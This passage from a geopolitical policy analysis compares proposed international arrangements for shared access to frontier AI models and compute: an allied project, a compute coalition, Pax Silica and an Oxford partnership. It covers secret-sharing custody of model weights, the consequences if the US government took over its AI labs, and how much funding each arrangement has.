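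Belfield ranks an allied project against a purely private and a purely national one on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. The ranking is one person's judgment, but putting the allied project last on feasibility seems right.

### American companies' data centers in allied countries

*The Compute Coalition* would require much less of governments. Published on June 8, 2026, four days before the order against Anthropic, it proposes a network of partners with no formal structure. Companies would pay for the data centers, as they already do, and governments would mainly help get them built faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would.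 A typical project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

The United States would gain sites, electricity and some relief from local opposition to data centers. It would also depend less on the Gulf, which the proposal describes as too exposed to war and too close to China to host most of the foreign buildout. The proposal also suggests export rules that favor coalition members. Washington would negotiate these rules with allies instead of imposing them the way it imposed the diffusion rule.

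The authors acknowledge that hosting does not bring control of the models, but they think a host gains influence because it can tax, inspect and regulate a company that has invested there. They compare hosts to the oil producers in OPEC, and suggest that a single-digit share of the world's compute would be enough to impose significant costs if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. They estimate that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so if a host closed a gigawatt, the companies supplying its customers would lose nearly $2 billion a month in sales. A company would take that threat seriously, but a government that had taken over a lab for security reasons might accept the loss. The host would also cut off its own users and scare away future investors.

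The Carnegie and Oxford groups disagree most about whether allies can do without the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie say that worries about American reliability are understandable, but that American technology, capital and leadership are indispensable. They think coalitions of middle powers would be too small to compete with China or would tie democracies to unreliable partners. The June order gave allies more reason to worry about American reliability but did not reduce their dependence on the United States.

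### Pax Silica

The State Department launched the Pax Silica initiative in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists the seven founders as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories. Canada attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but did not join. Bean defends the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but lists common criticisms of it, including that Canada is absent and that the initiative is unfocused, centered on the United States and not binding.

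The declaration's text supports the last complaint. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members encourage joint work on everything from minerals to frontier models, and express support for cooperation on investment screening, unfair trade practices and the protection of sensitive technology. They also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, and it has no budget, voting rules or procedure for a member that loses access.

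In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment contrasted this promise with the diffusion rule and noted that the promise did not yet come with licensing requirements. In June, Commerce imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic's models that covered every member. Thirty-five countries signed a related statement on AI that same month. ITIF describes the statement as focusing partly on wider access, and it also commits the signatories to favor growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The State Department published the list of signatories on June 26, when foreigners still needed a license to use Fable 5.

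Ten members went further on November 15 by signing the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE (Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). No EU country signed. The ten proposed five working groups, including one on adopting advanced AI, where a member could at least raise a complaint about access. But the declaration is mainly about preventing technology leaks, and allies are asked to help protect models they may not get to use.

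China objects to the group for a different reason. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it an "exclusive small circle" that politicizes the supply chain. The criticism is unlikely to concern the members much, because excluding China is more or less the group's purpose.

### Who could open the weights

Of the four designs, Belfield's comes closest to offering allies their own copy of an American model's weights. Members could use the partnership's model over a network, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed organizations in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations. Inspectors, perhaps from a new international agency, would check that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for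 dangerous uses. The comparison understates what an ally would gain, because a power station needs new fuel every couple of years, while an ally could keep using its copy of the weights without further shipments.

In the same paper, Belfield also discusses chips that would start a large training run only after several governments had approved it cryptographically. This would give each government a veto over new models but no right to use existing ones. It could even hurt allies, because the US government could refuse to approve a run on chips in Canada.

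Secret sharing, a technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, would suit shared custody better. Each of *n* members would store an encrypted copy of the weights. The partnership would split the key into *n* shares, so that any *k* of them could rebuild it and any smaller number would reveal nothing. If *r* members might refuse to cooperate and spies might steal the shares of *c* members, the threshold has to satisfy

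$$c < k \le n - r$$

Belfield's partnership would have nine members, the United States and the eight allies named above. If Washington refused to open the model and the three East Asian allies felt obliged to follow, five members would remain. If spies had also stolen two shares, the threshold would have to be at least three, so that the spies could not open the model, and at most five, so that the remaining members could. Five would give the most protection against theft.

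For the arrangement to work, members would have to deposit each new version before any dispute began and test that it was really the newest. Once the members opened the model, whoever ran the machines could copy it, so secret sharing protects a reserve copy better than one in daily use. The United States would also keep its own copy whatever the others did. It has little reason to agree to such a rule except in return for something it wants, so allies should ask for the rule before they pay for the cluster.

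### The day after a takeover

Suppose each arrangement is up and running when the US government takes over its labs and decides to keep the newest models at home.

France, as a member of the Oxford partnership, would lose American models but still have access to the partnership's own model, the staff who built it, and the chips in members' data centers. Any capacity the partnership rented from American cloud companies would be at risk. The greater damage would come later, if Washington also stopped chip sales. The blueprint assumes that the cost of a leading training run grows 2.4 times a year. If the partnership could not expand, after two years the leading runs would cost nearly six times as much as its own. France would still have a usable model, but it would become steadily less competitive.

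As a member of Belfield's partnership, Britain would have helped pay for a cluster in the United States that American agencies guarded. If it had only network access, it could lose the model within a day. If a licensed British organization held the weights and the key was also in Britain, it would keep the last version the partnership had sent. It could not move its share of the cluster to Britain. Its best leverage would be to withhold the next payment, which it could do because Belfield's partnership would decide on and pay for each new cluster separately.

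In the compute coalition, Finland would host buildings, power lines and perhaps thousands of chips, most of them owned by American companies. The lab's new managers could withdraw the models over the network. Finland would then be in a weaker position than the UAE, where a local company probably owns the chips. A coalition host would do better to insist on local ownership of some of the chips.

Pax Silica itself would give Japan the least, only a promise that the United States would endeavor to give trusted partners access. A takeover would make that promise more meaningful, because the US government would control the labs, whose models now belong to private companies. It could then provide access itself, and could no longer blame a company if the promise were broken. Japan would still have no way to enforce the promise.

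Only the Oxford partnership would give its members a model that the US government had never controlled. It would also take the longest to build. If a takeover happened before the first model was ready, members would have half-finished data centers and need American chips more than before.

### What has money behind it

By December 2026, Pax Silica had the most government support, though little confirmed funding. In March, the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The fund is not for training models, and even the full amount would cover less than a quarter of the cost of one leading training run, by the blueprint's 2026 estimate.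 The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The public listing gave that program's total funding as $0, and Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed a recipient by mid-November.

Companies are already spending the money the compute coalition needs, nearly $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, but they choose sites based on profit. No government has joined a coalition on Carnegie's terms. The American AI Exports Program helps companies sell abroad but does not give buyers a say in supply.

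Belfield's partnership is only a proposal. The Genesis agreement with Japan is the closest existing arrangement, but it is far too small to fund a frontier lab.

The Oxford partnership has no known government funding either. Some of the machines it hoped to use already exist, including Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which has about 24,000 AI processors. The blueprint also depended on EU gigafactories by 2027, but they are running late. France and the UAE are pursuing a joint data-center venture worth more than $30 billion, which shows that middle powers can raise this much money together. So far the money is for buildings and chips, and nobody has announced a model that the two countries would own jointly.
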